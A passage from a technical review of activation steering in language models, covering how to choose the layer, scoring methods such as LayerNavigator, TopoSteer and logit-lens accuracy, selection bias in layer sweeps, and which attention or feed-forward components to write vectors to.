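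These figures are far higher than the predictor's share in *Where to Steer*, but most of the benefit comes from choosing layers by whether the answer that matches the trait is "yes" or "no", which varies by statement. Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a classifier to predict that answer and chose one fixed set of layers for each. With three layers, the detailed ranker beat this two-way choice in only 4 of 12 comparisons in Llama and none in Aya. Finding the two sets by full search took 155 times as much computation as training the ranker. With equal computation, the ranker won 8 of the 12 comparisons in Llama and none in Aya.

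Some layers may be better for steering the model towards "yes" and others towards "no". This could partly explain the gains in *Where to Steer* too, since its questions come from the same collection of model-written tests and its predictor also takes the whole prompt as input.

In the multi-layer test by Gadgil and colleagues, steering at a second layer raised steerability for ordinary contrastive vectors from 1.50 to 1.75 in Llama and from 1.68 to 2.09 in Qwen. Adding a third layer lowered it slightly. For vectors learned separately for each prompt, steering at a second layer roughly halved steerability, from 2.36 to 1.19 in Llama. The method learned those vectors from unsteered states, but the second steered layer receives a state that the first vector has already changed.

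Steering every layer can also hurt when the intervention multiplies activations instead of adding a vector. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the feed-forward neurons in each layer of Qwen2.5-3B and multiplied the activations of the 100 most active on a school or university subject by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. Doing this in all 36 layers lowered accuracy on a test of academic knowledge from 31.56% to 29.41%. When they kept only the 21 layers that had individually helped on validation questions, accuracy rose to 32.92%.

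Selecting layers therefore improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, mostly by preventing a loss. Steering at layer 18 alone, the best single layer, had already raised accuracy on the validation questions by 1.17 points, so the other 20 layers may have added little. On Qwen3-8B, the same selective procedure improved accuracy by only 0.45 points.

### Choosing a layer in larger models

Sweeps take more compute as models grow, and researchers who work with large models often choose the layer in other ways. *From Behavior to Mechanism* steered Llama 3.3 70B towards asking a clarifying question instead of answering. A linear probe on the residual stream predicted this behaviour with 83% to 87% accuracy at layers 36 to 76 of the model's 80. The paper steered at layer 40, near the start of this range, so that half the network would come after the write.

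At that layer, the share of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts was 0% at α = −12, 40% with no vector written, and 86% at α = +12. The residual stream's typical length there was 12.1, so the largest vectors written were about as long as the stream. A smaller vector might have worked at another layer, but the steering results did not influence the choice of layer. The vector was computed from 50 other prompts, although the probe scores used all 100.

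McKenzie and colleagues chose their layers after seeing some results. For Llama 3.3 70B, they took directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 but wrote them at layer 33, because this gave better text and self-corrections that were easier to interpret. For Gemma-2-27B, they ran all their experiments at both layers 22 and 34 and reported layer 22, where the model corrected itself more often. They acknowledge that the choice for Llama could introduce bias, though they made it before the main experiments in which they switched features off.

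The effect of choosing a favourable layer depends on the claim. Gemma-2-27B stayed below 1% even at its more favourable layer, so choosing that layer made the contrast with the Llama model smaller. Choosing a favourable layer for Llama made the contrast larger, and its 3.8% rate may not be typical of other layers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.6-27B at its "best operating layer", layer 32. Reports of a best layer should always include the data and the score used to choose it.

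### Why the chosen layer needs new test data

Picking the layer with the highest score overstates how good that layer is, whether the score comes from one question or a whole dataset, but averaging over many questions reduces this bias. If 32 layers are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of σ per question, the top-scoring layer looks better than it is by about 2.07σ/√n, where n is the number of questions. That is 0.93σ with 5 questions and 0.12σ with 300.

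*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* first compares ten combinations of layer and strength on five questions. If all ten were equally good, the highest score could be too high by up to about 0.7σ. That may do little harm if the comparison is only used to pick a setting for later tests, but the highest score is not a valid estimate of how well steering works.

With enough validation data, almost all of the gain from choosing a layer and strength carries over to new examples. Raj chose layers and strengths on 68 to 300 validation examples per behaviour, then tested them unchanged on new examples. The average gain was 0.125 on the validation examples and 0.124 on the new ones. Side effects were less predictable, and under the strictest limit most settings lost too much accuracy on new benchmark questions.

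Nelwan and Wicaksono show the same contrast between large and small samples. They chose the best fixed set of three layers once on separate training questions and once on the test questions. Choosing on the test questions raised the apparent gain by less than two percentage points for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and trait. For the other combination, which had only eight test questions, it rose from 11.1 to 14.9 points.

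### Why sweeps disagree

The widest search so far, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), found no common best layer. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families on simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the past tense of a verb. The researchers recorded vectors while each model did a task with examples in the prompt, then used them to try to make the model do the task without examples. The function vector method adds the combined average output of selected attention heads, while the task vector method replaces the state at one layer.

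The best range of layers varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in only 52% of the combinations of model and task, and task vectors did so in 35%. These figures may be too high, because the function-vector search for a 32-layer model covered 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, and the score was the best result on only 50 word pairs.

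Sweeps agree much more closely when they use the same model and method. Raj swept Llama 2 7B Chat and chose layers 11 to 13 for seven behaviours, and Gadgil and colleagues chose layers 11 and 13 for most of theirs. Both used contrastive activation addition and two-choice questions, some of which came from the same source.

Which layer ranks best can depend on the score, even with the same data. In an invented example, steering at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 shifts the log-odds by 1 each time at layer A and by 0, 0 and 1.6 at layer B, and negative strengths produce equal and opposite shifts. Layer A ranks first by the slope used in *Where to Steer*, with 0.86 against 0.69. Layer B ranks first by the largest effect at any strength, which is closer to Raj's criterion.

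A sweep that scores a single token may also lead to a layer that works poorly for long text. Raj's settings, which had worked on multiple-choice answers, gave mixed results in free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, negative steering lowered sycophancy from 2.29 to 1.35 and positive steering raised it to 2.77, as intended. For refusal, both directions lowered the score, from 2.62 to 2.25 with negative steering and to 2.51 with positive steering. For hallucination, both raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj did not repeat the sweep on free text, so the problem could be the layer, the strength or the vector.

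Sometimes steering fails at every layer because of how the model was trained. Xu could compute a direction for analogies in every base model, but steering had little effect at any layer of the Gemma-2 base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Steering worked well in the instruction-tuned versions.

### The rule of steering near the middle

Many researchers steer near the middle without testing every layer. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses an intermediate layer, citing earlier work that found the best layer to be consistent across datasets. *Steering Awareness* (2025) steers about two thirds of the way through the model, also based on earlier work.

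The rule is a good rough guide for vectors computed from examples. On a depth scale from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, Raj used sweeps to choose layers between 0.35 and 0.52 in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and between 0.63 and 0.70 in Qwen2.5 7B. For Qwen-1.5-14B, Gadgil and colleagues most often chose layers 21 and 31, at depths of about 0.54 and 0.79. None of these layers is in the first third of the model or among its last few layers.

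The middle layer is a less reliable choice. It is a few layers above all the layers Raj chose for Llama 2 and a few layers below those for Qwen2.5. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering at the middle layer had no effect on Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B, while steering at another layer redirected the output of both. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the effective layers depend so strongly on the concept that testing one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when it would work well at another. Raj's chosen layers varied less across seven behaviours, by at most four layers within a model, but all seven behaviours were scored on multiple-choice answers.

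Steering in the middle layers may also affect behaviours other than the one targeted. Raj steered one behaviour at a time at seven depths and measured the effect on the other six, always using a vector 20% as long as the residual stream vector. The average side effect was largest at a depth of 0.42, where it was 0.036, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. Steering worked best in a range that includes this depth for three of the four models, so middle layers may give stronger results partly because writing there changes many behaviours at once.

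A sensible sweep starts with layers between about a third and four fifths of the way through the model and uses several steering strengths at each. If the best layer is at the edge of that range, it makes sense to widen the range. The exact middle layer is no more likely to work than the layers next to it. If no layer in the range works, the problem may be the vector or the model.

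## Choosing a layer from activations alone

Layer sweeps take many runs, so several researchers have looked for a quicker first step, a score that ranks the layers before anyone steers the model. Most of these scores need only the activations already recorded to compute the steering vector. But they measure different properties, and some rank the same layers in nearly opposite orders.

### Separability and consistency

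Take one layer and a set of matched pairs, each with a concept example and a contrast example. For pair i, let δᵢ be the concept activation minus the contrast activation. The average of all the δᵢ is the difference in means, v. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score a layer by adding two terms:

score = D + C

D = B / (B + W)

C = average of cos(δᵢ, v)

The first term, D, measures separability. When every activation is projected onto v, B is the variance due to the gap between the two class averages, and W is the variance within the classes. D approaches 1 when the classes are far apart relative to the spread within them. The second term, C, measures consistency and equals 1 when every pair differs in the same direction. The idea is that a single vector should work best at layers where the concept stands out and the examples agree on its direction. Sun and colleagues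 reported that choosing layers this way steered better than existing selection methods and took almost no extra computation.

Separability alone may be enough. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, found that the index d′ reliably identifies the best steering layer. On its usual definition, d′ is the gap between the class averages along v, divided by the standard deviation within the classes. For classes of equal size, this gives

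D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so D and d′ rank layers identically when they use the same activations.

### The spread of the differences

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that can do the reverse. It treats the difference vectors as points and scores each layer by the total length of their minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that joins all the points. A higher score is better. The method first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation at that layer, so that layers with large activations don't automatically score higher. A second variant then scales every difference vector to length 1, which leaves only the directions.

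An invented example shows how the scores can disagree. It has three pairs of examples and two numbers per activation, and it skips the standardisation. Every contrast example has the activation (0, 0), so each concept activation equals its difference vector. The steering vector is (3, 0) at all three layers.

| Layer | Difference vectors | D | C | D + C | Tree length | Tree length, directions only |
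|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (6, 0) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | (3, 4), (3, 0), (3, −4) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 8 | 1.79 |

At layer 10, the class averages along v are 3 and 0, so B is 1.5², or 2.25. The variance is 2/3 in the concept class and 0 in the contrast class, so W is their average, 1/3, and D is 2.25/2.58, or 0.87. The tree connects 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, for a length of 2. At layer 20, the tree connects the middle vector to each of the other two, for a length of 4 + 4 = 8. The three vectors' cosines with v are 0.6, 1 and 0.6, so C is their average, 0.73.

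LayerNavigator would therefore choose layer 10, which has the shortest tree. TopoSteer would choose layer 20, where the examples disagree most.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the tree length and D can always be pulled apart in this way. If the class averages stay fixed and the deviations from them grow by a factor σ, the tree grows by the same factor, while

D(σ) = B / (B + σ²W)

falls. Doubling the deviations at layer 10 gives (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0), which doubles the tree length to 4 and lowers D to 0.63. The standardisation adds to the conflict. A wide gap between the classes raises the standard deviation by which each coordinate is divided, and so shortens the tree. If the gap contributes as much variance as the scatter within the classes in every coordinate, the tree is 29% shorter than it would be without the gap.

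The proof shows that the two scores can disagree, but not which one finds better layers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the spread matters because the difference in means averages over those same examples. That is a reason to examine the spread, but hardly a reason to prefer a wide one, since a single average represents scattered examples less well than similar ones. Support for the score therefore has to come from experiments.

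### What the comparison with LayerNavigator found

The main experiment tested five Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. The vectors and scores for each trait came from about 700 pairs, and the result was tested on 100 other examples. Each method chose one, two or three layers per model, giving 15 comparisons across the five models.

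Nguyen and colleagues count ten wins, four losses and a tie for TopoSteer against LayerNavigator, using the better of TopoSteer's two variants in each comparison. The main variant, which keeps the lengths of the difference vectors, won seven, lost seven and tied one. The variant that uses only directions got the same ten wins by itself.

Averaging over all 15 combinations shows the size of the differences more clearly. The figures are the average probability of the answer that matches the trait.

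| Method of choosing layers | All five models | Without Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Separability (D) alone | 77.1% | 81.6% |
| Random layers | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| TopoSteer, main variant | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| Trial steering and a trained ranker | 81.3% | 84.4% |

The last row shows Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, which chooses layers for each question and took nearly twice as long to run. It beat the directions-only variant on every model except Qwen2.5-3B.

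Random layers already achieve more than half of LayerNavigator's gain over no steering, so choosing layers by score adds little here. TopoSteer's main variant performs about as well as LayerNavigator. The directions-only variant's large advantage comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where it raised the result from 64.3% to 71.8% with one layer, from 64.2% to 77.6% with two, and from 66.2% to 79.7% with three. The main variant left that model below its unsteered result of 64.3% with two or three layers.

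The Qwen gain may come from how the test is scored. On one trait, conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while the directions-only variant chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and reached 84.9%. Writing that late mostly changes the scores of particular tokens, and this test scores only the answers "Yes" and "No", so the same layers could do much worse on longer text. The experiment also used a single strength, α = 1, with each layer's vector at its natural length, so a layer could score best because its vector happened to have a suitable length.

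The result for separability alone conflicts with the finding of Hundia and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-3B, choosing layers by separability alone led to layers where steering hurt performance, which fell to 56.4% with three layers. On the other four models, this method was slightly better than random choice. Perhaps d′ is reliable for some models and datasets and misleading for others.

The yes-or-no format also affects the scores. Each difference vector includes a step from the "No" token to the "Yes" token if "Yes" is the answer that matches the trait, and the opposite step if "No" is. In a balanced dataset these steps cancel in the average, so they don't affect the steering vector, but they split the difference vectors into two equal groups. A layer dominated by the answer token can therefore have low consistency even if the trait itself has a stable direction. Removing the yes-or-no axis from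 the activations brought LayerNavigator's ranking closer to TopoSteer's for one trait but moved it further away for the other five.

When steering at several layers, the first write changes the activations on which the later layers' scores depend. Nguyen and colleagues tried recomputing the vectors and scores after each write. For two and three layers, the main variant averaged 78.9% with recomputing and 79.3% when all the layers were chosen at once, so the extra passes did not help.

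### Agreement at the end of the prompt

Recording activations before the model starts to answer avoids the problem of the answer token. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* does this with five pairs of opposing instructions for each concept and 100 questions, which gives 500 difference vectors per layer. Each comes from the last token of the prompt. The score, prompt-boundary alignment, is their average pairwise cosine:

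A = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

In the invented example, A is 1.00 at layers 10 and 15. At layer 20 the three cosines are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.28, so A is 0.31.

Alignment is nearly equivalent to LayerNavigator's consistency term. With many examples, C is approximately the square root of A, provided that a few long difference vectors don't dominate the average. Alignment is nearly the opposite of TopoSteer's directions-only variant, because two vectors of length 1 are √(2 − 2 cos) apart, so low cosines produce a long tree. If both scores were computed from the same vectors, the top layer in one ranking would tend to be near the bottom of the other.

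The evidence for alignment comes from experiments on free text rather than single answers. They covered 20 concepts, from flattery and hedging to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The steering vectors themselves were computed from activations averaged over the answers, because vectors made this way steered better. A language model scored the steered answers for how well they expressed the concept and for coherence, and the goal was to maximise the average of the two scores.

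An automatic search then looked for the best combination of layer and strength, using earlier results to select each trial. Each trial required generating and scoring 100 answers. With all layers available, the search needed 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of the best result it eventually found. Limiting it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut this to 8.2, a reduction of 39.8%. The best result changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average.

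This is a practical gain, but it does not show that alignment is the best way to shorten the list. The paper does not report the natural comparison, a search limited to 15 middle layers. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the best layer found was between 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 concepts. A fixed window around the middle would have contained nearly all the best layers. In Llama 3.3 70B the best layers were more spread out, mostly from 24 to 45, so a concept-specific score can help more there. That model also had the largest saving in trials, at 42.7%.

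The shortlist of 15 layers contained the best layer in 75% of the 60 combinations of model and concept. Picking 15 layers at random would have included it in about a third. In 8 combinations, searching only the shortlist noticeably lowered the final result, by as much as 10.8 points. In one of these, the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 2 2B, alignment peaked in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, near the end of the model.

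A second check can catch some of these failures in advance. It computes alignment again, from activations averaged over the answers, and correlates the two profiles across layers. When the correlation is below 0.2, the paper recommends searching the top 15 layers from each profile, usually 20 to 25 layers in total. This cut the failures from eight to four and raised the share of best layers included in the search to 83%.

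### Concepts whose direction depends on context

High alignment at a layer does not guarantee that a concept is easy to steer. Two concepts can have similar alignment, but the remaining differences among each concept's vectors can have different causes. They might come from the wording of the instructions, or the concept itself might have a different direction for each question.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* separates these causes with a ratio called concept granularity:

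granularity = γ / A

Here γ is the average cosine between difference vectors that share a question but come from different pairs of instructions, and A is the average over all pairs of vectors, as before. Suppose there are two questions and two pairs of instructions. For both instruction pairs, the first question gives the direction (1, 0) and the second gives (0.6, 0.8). Of the six pairs of vectors, the two that share a question have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of 0.6, so γ is 1, A is 0.73 and granularity is 1.36. If both questions gave the same direction, granularity would be 1.

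A high value means that different instructions produce similar vectors for the same question, but the vectors' direction changes from one question to the next, so a single steering vector has to be a compromise. In Gemma 3 27B, the value averaged over layers ranged from 0.73 for making up facts to 1.18 for references to books and media. The value can fall below 1 because vectors from the same pair of instructions can point in similar directions across questions.

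Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best steering result and at 0.44 with the number of trials needed to get close to it. These correlations are moderate, and −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. They are still useful because granularity is available before any steering run, when a researcher has to decide how extensive the search should be.

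Better instructions seem unlikely to remove the problem. The question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and the particular combination of the two for 42%. When the researchers reweighted the instructions for eight concepts to favour the most consistent ones, the new vector had a cosine above 0.99 with the old one, and the steering score changed by 0.1 points. For a concept with high granularity, it may be worth using several vectors, each for a different kind of question.

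### Logit-lens accuracy

A score can also take the desired output into account. Billa applies the logit lens at each layer and counts how often the correct next token comes first:

accuracy at layer ℓ = correct first-ranked tokens / number of prompts

This is the main component of Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile. The reasoning is that adding a direction should raise a token's probability if the readout already connects that direction with the token. In Billa's main tests, each prompt has a one-token answer, such as the next day in "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The steering vector is the mean activation for prompts with one target answer minus the mean for all the others. Billa adds it to the activations for the other prompts and measures how much the target's probability rises.

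Accuracy at the best layer predicted which concepts would respond to steering. In five models, its rank correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 families of prompts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. Tokenisation left 23 usable families in four of the models. In Gemma-2-2B, the Europe and Asia family reached a peak accuracy of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. Both values were zero for the ancient and modern family.

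Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the three other models. Billa also added each vector at its natural length, which varied greatly between concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector for Europe and Asia had a length of 112.5, compared with 13.9 for even and odd numbers. Steering towards "odd" hardly worked despite a peak accuracy of 0.27. Billa attributes this to the vector's poor match with the word's output direction, but its short length may have contributed.

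For five broader tasks, the correlation between accuracy and steering effect across the layers of Gemma-2-2B was 0.72 to 0.87. Accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and peaked at layers 23 to 25, the last three of the model's 26. The peaks were similarly late in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. These peaks are much later than the middle layers that usually work best in sweeps for behaviours such as sycophancy. Late peaks make sense for one-word factual answers because, near the output, the difference in means already points towards the word that the test measures.

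The same fact weakens the evidence, because the prediction and the outcome both pass through the model's readout. A layer whose states the readout can decode tends to score well on both. Depth also explains part of the correlation, since accuracy and steering effect both rise towards the end of the model. The rank correlation pooled over the five tasks was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.51. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

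The most informative comparison is with a rule that uses no score. The table shows how much the target's probability rose in Gemma-2-2B at the layer each method chose.

| Task | Best layer by full sweep | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
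| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, worked as well as choosing the layer by score on three tasks and somewhat worse on two. The score did this well only because the final layer was excluded. When that layer was allowed, choosing by score led to steering there for geography, which achieved 0.1% of the best effect. So for single-token answers in this model, the score mostly shows that one should steer at a late layer.

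The plain logit lens is much better than a trained probe for choosing a layer. A linear classifier separated target prompts from others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, led to worse layer choices than the plain logit lens on four of the five tasks. For analogies, steering at the layer chosen with the tuned lens achieved 8% of the best effect. Probes and tuned lenses are better at finding information in early layers, but a plain steering vector does not benefit from their learned corrections.

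Billa also tested whether layers that react strongly to noise are good places to steer, and found that steering tended to work better at the less sensitive layers. Billa measured sensitivity by adding random vectors 1% as long as the residual stream and dividing the change in the logits by the length of the added vector. The correlation between sensitivity and the steering effect was −0.71 over all five tasks, and between −0.73 and −0.99 within each task. Depth probably contributes here as well, because the residual stream is longer in late layers, which makes the model less sensitive to a vector of a given length, and the steering effect on these tasks also increases with depth.

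The logit-lens score has no obvious equivalent for a trait that shows only over a whole answer. For refusal in a small Llama model, Billa instead used the separability of harmful and harmless prompts. Across eight layers, separability had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. This supports using separability to choose a layer, but does not show whether logit-lens accuracy works for anything longer than a word.

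### Layers where an instruction takes effect

A prompt that produces the desired behaviour can also suggest which layer to use. If the prompt changes the activations mainly at certain layers, a vector might work well there too.

*Steer Like the LLM* measures an instruction's local effect at a layer, using answers that a model wrote while following the instruction, for example to flatter the user. It first runs each answer through the model with the instruction. To keep one layer from using the instruction, it then replaces that layer's input activations at the instruction's tokens with activations from an uninstructed run, leaving the layer's other inputs unchanged. The local effect is the difference between the layer's outputs with and without this replacement.

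The test covered three traits in three models, and the local effect did not fade smoothly with depth. The paper on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, had already chosen steering layers by experiment. In 8 of the 9 combinations, its layer was either the last one with a strong local effect or the one directly after it. Beyond this point, the total change caused by the instruction also began to level off. A plausible explanation is that the model has extracted the relevant information from the instruction by then and still has enough layers left to use it.

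Eight matches out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the profiles were very similar across traits within each model, so the test has closer to three independent cases than nine. The rule also accepts either of two neighbouring layers and requires a judgement about what counts as a strong effect. One of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B, was not part of the persona-vector work, and *Steer Like the LLM* itself set that model's layer to 16. The rule is still attractive for complex behaviours because it needs no target token or steering run, though it does need a prompt that works.

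### A procedure for choosing the layer

None of these scores is reliable enough to choose a layer on its own, but the following procedure uses them to reduce the number of layers to test.

1. **Split the data into three sets.** Use one to compute the vectors and scores, one to choose the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Paraphrases of the same question should stay in the same set.
2. **Choose a score that suits the output.** For a one-word answer, use logit-lens accuracy and leave out the final layer. For a trait in longer text, use alignment at the end of the prompt, and compare it with the layers where a working instruction takes effect.
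3. **Make a generous shortlist.** Fifteen layers is a reasonable number for a large model. Add a few evenly spaced layers that scored badly, because the best layer was missing from the 15-layer list in a quarter of the alignment tests. If the two alignment profiles disagree, include the top layers from both.
4. **Sweep the shortlist on the validation data.** Try several relative strengths at each layer, and score both the behaviour and the quality of the text. With 18 layers and four strengths, an 80-layer model needs 72 runs instead of 320. Allow more runs for a concept with high granularity.
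5. **Confirm the choice on the held-out data.** Fix the layer and strength first, then compare them with no steering, with matched random vectors, and with a middle layer whose strength was tuned on the same validation data. If the middle layer does equally well, the score has not helped for this concept, and the next search can start from the middle.

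## Which component and which token positions to write to

Within a chosen layer, a vector can be written to several components and at one or more token positions, of which a prompt and its answer can have thousands. Writing to many of these components amounts to the same operation with a different vector. The choice of token positions determines how the effect spreads through the text.

### Places to write within a layer

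In the standard design, attention runs before the feed-forward block, so the choice of component determines which blocks of the same layer a write can affect. The write can affect all later layers whichever component is chosen.

| Place of the write | Blocks in the same layer that can respond | What the residual stream receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | Attention and feed-forward | The vector |
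| Attention output | Feed-forward | The vector |
| Stream after attention | Feed-forward | The vector |
| Output of one head | Feed-forward | The vector times that head's part of the output matrix |
| Input of the attention output projection | Feed-forward | The vector times the whole output matrix |
| Feed-forward output | None | The vector |
| Stream after the layer | None | The vector |

Writing a fixed vector to the attention output has the same effect as writing it to the stream after attention, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The same is true of the feed-forward output and the stream after the layer. Gemma 2 and 3 are exceptions, since they normalise each block's output before adding it. Papers that compare these places usually compute a new vector at each one, so any difference in their results must come from the vectors.

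Writing to a single attention head allows a much smaller range of changes than writing to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 heads in a layer outputs 128 numbers, which the output matrix turns into 4,096. Adding a vector to a head's output is therefore exactly equivalent to adding some vector to the stream, but most stream vectors can't be produced this way.

At some sites, a written vector can affect little of the model's computation. A vector written to the last layer's feed-forward output can act only through the readout, like the last-layer vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. In models that run attention and feed-forward in parallel, the feed-forward block does not receive a vector written to the attention output of the same layer.

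### Writing to three heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that produce a persona, such as a humorous or an evil one. For six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they computed a difference-in-means vector at the input and output of every block. In the residual stream, this vector changed direction sharply after the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then kept nearly the same direction through the remaining layers. When they steered one block's output at a time, only those attention blocks strengthened the persona much, except for hallucination in Qwen, where the attention block of layer 19 did so instead of layer 20's.

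They then scored each head in the chosen layer:

score of head i = cᵢ · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H)

Here cᵢ is the head's contribution to the persona vector after the output matrix, and H is the number of heads. Suppose three heads contribute (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (2, 1). Their scores are 4, 3 and −2. The scores always sum to the squared length of the total, here 5, so each score measures how much its head adds to the persona vector or, if negative, subtracts from it.

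In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Setting top-scoring heads to zero, starting with those in layer 20 of Qwen, sharply weakened personas that a system prompt had induced, while removing random heads did not.

The main comparison covered five ways of steering. Its score is the average persona rating, out of 100, that a method can reach while a second model rates the text's coherence at 80 or above. These are the results for strengthening two of the personas:

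| Place of the write | Humorous, Qwen | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three top-scoring heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Those heads plus the opposing ones | 41.1 | 25.9 |

Writing to the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, where each case was either strengthening or suppressing one of six personas. In Llama, writing to the stream after attention worked best for strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

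Izawa and colleagues attribute the advantage to noise in the residual stream, which carries everything earlier blocks have added, so its difference in means picks up unrelated content. This is plausible, but the result reflects the choice of vector more than the site, because multiplying the head vectors by the output matrix and adding their sum to the stream after attention would give the same model output. Selecting heads filters the vector, and in Llama it limits the write to a subspace of at most 384 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

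The filter may be harder to apply in larger models, because Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their results also show that the coherence rating was necessary, since steering Qwen through the residual stream changed accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

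A smaller comparison also favours vectors from attention. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) used contrastive vectors to make models less toxic. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, writing to the attention outputs lowered toxicity from 25.5% to 12.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.7 to 14.3. Writing to the feed-forward outputs lowered toxicity to zero but raised perplexity above 100, and the model no longer produced usable text. In Gemma 2 2B, writing to the attention outputs gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity than writing to the feed-forward outputs. Each site had its own vectors, but the same strength setting was used for all of them, so some of the difference may come from the vectors' lengths.

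Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, wrote to the input of the attention output projection. For each concept, they added up the unembedding directions of related words and kept only the sign of each coordinate. They wrote this pattern in a band of middle layers until the concept appeared. Across four models, this produced fluent text about the concept 60% to 77% of the time. It is unclear why this works, because the output matrix mixes the coordinates, so the residual stream receives a different direction from the one written. The choice of signs does matter, since in a related test on classifiers for other media, the pattern always produced the target class and a version with shuffled signs never did.

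### What a weight change can do that a write cannot

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* approaches the choice of site through fine-tuning. It asks where a write would have to go to imitate a small change in the weights. In most current models, the feed-forward block computes

FF(x) = D z, with z = φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux

where x is the normalised stream, G, U and D are weight matrices, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Small changes to all three matrices change the output by approximately

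(ΔD) z + D [φ′(Gx) ⊙ Ux ⊙ (ΔG)x + φ(Gx) ⊙ (ΔU)x]

Adding a small vector δ to x instead gives

D [φ′(Gx) ⊙ Ux ⊙ Gδ + φ(Gx) ⊙ Uδ]

The brackets match if Gδ = (ΔG)x and Uδ = (ΔU)x. Together, these conditions usually give more equations than δ has entries, so a single vector can normally satisfy them only approximately. The second formula has no counterpart to the term (ΔD)z, but adding a vector after the block can supply it directly.

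The paper recommends writing to the residual stream after the whole layer, because the feed-forward output accounts for only 40% to 70% of the length of the layer's output and fine-tuning also changes what attention contributes. This reasoning applies to writes that depend on the current state, since a function of the full stream can use information that the feed-forward output lacks. Adding a fixed vector to the feed-forward output has the same effect as adding it to the stream after the layer.

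The method itself trains a state-dependent write at every layer:

h′ = h + B φ(Ah)

A reduces the stream to a few numbers and B expands them again. The main tests omitted φ, which made the write linear in h. The method trained at most 0.04% of the model's parameters and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, across four models and six benchmarks of reasoning and long-context tasks.

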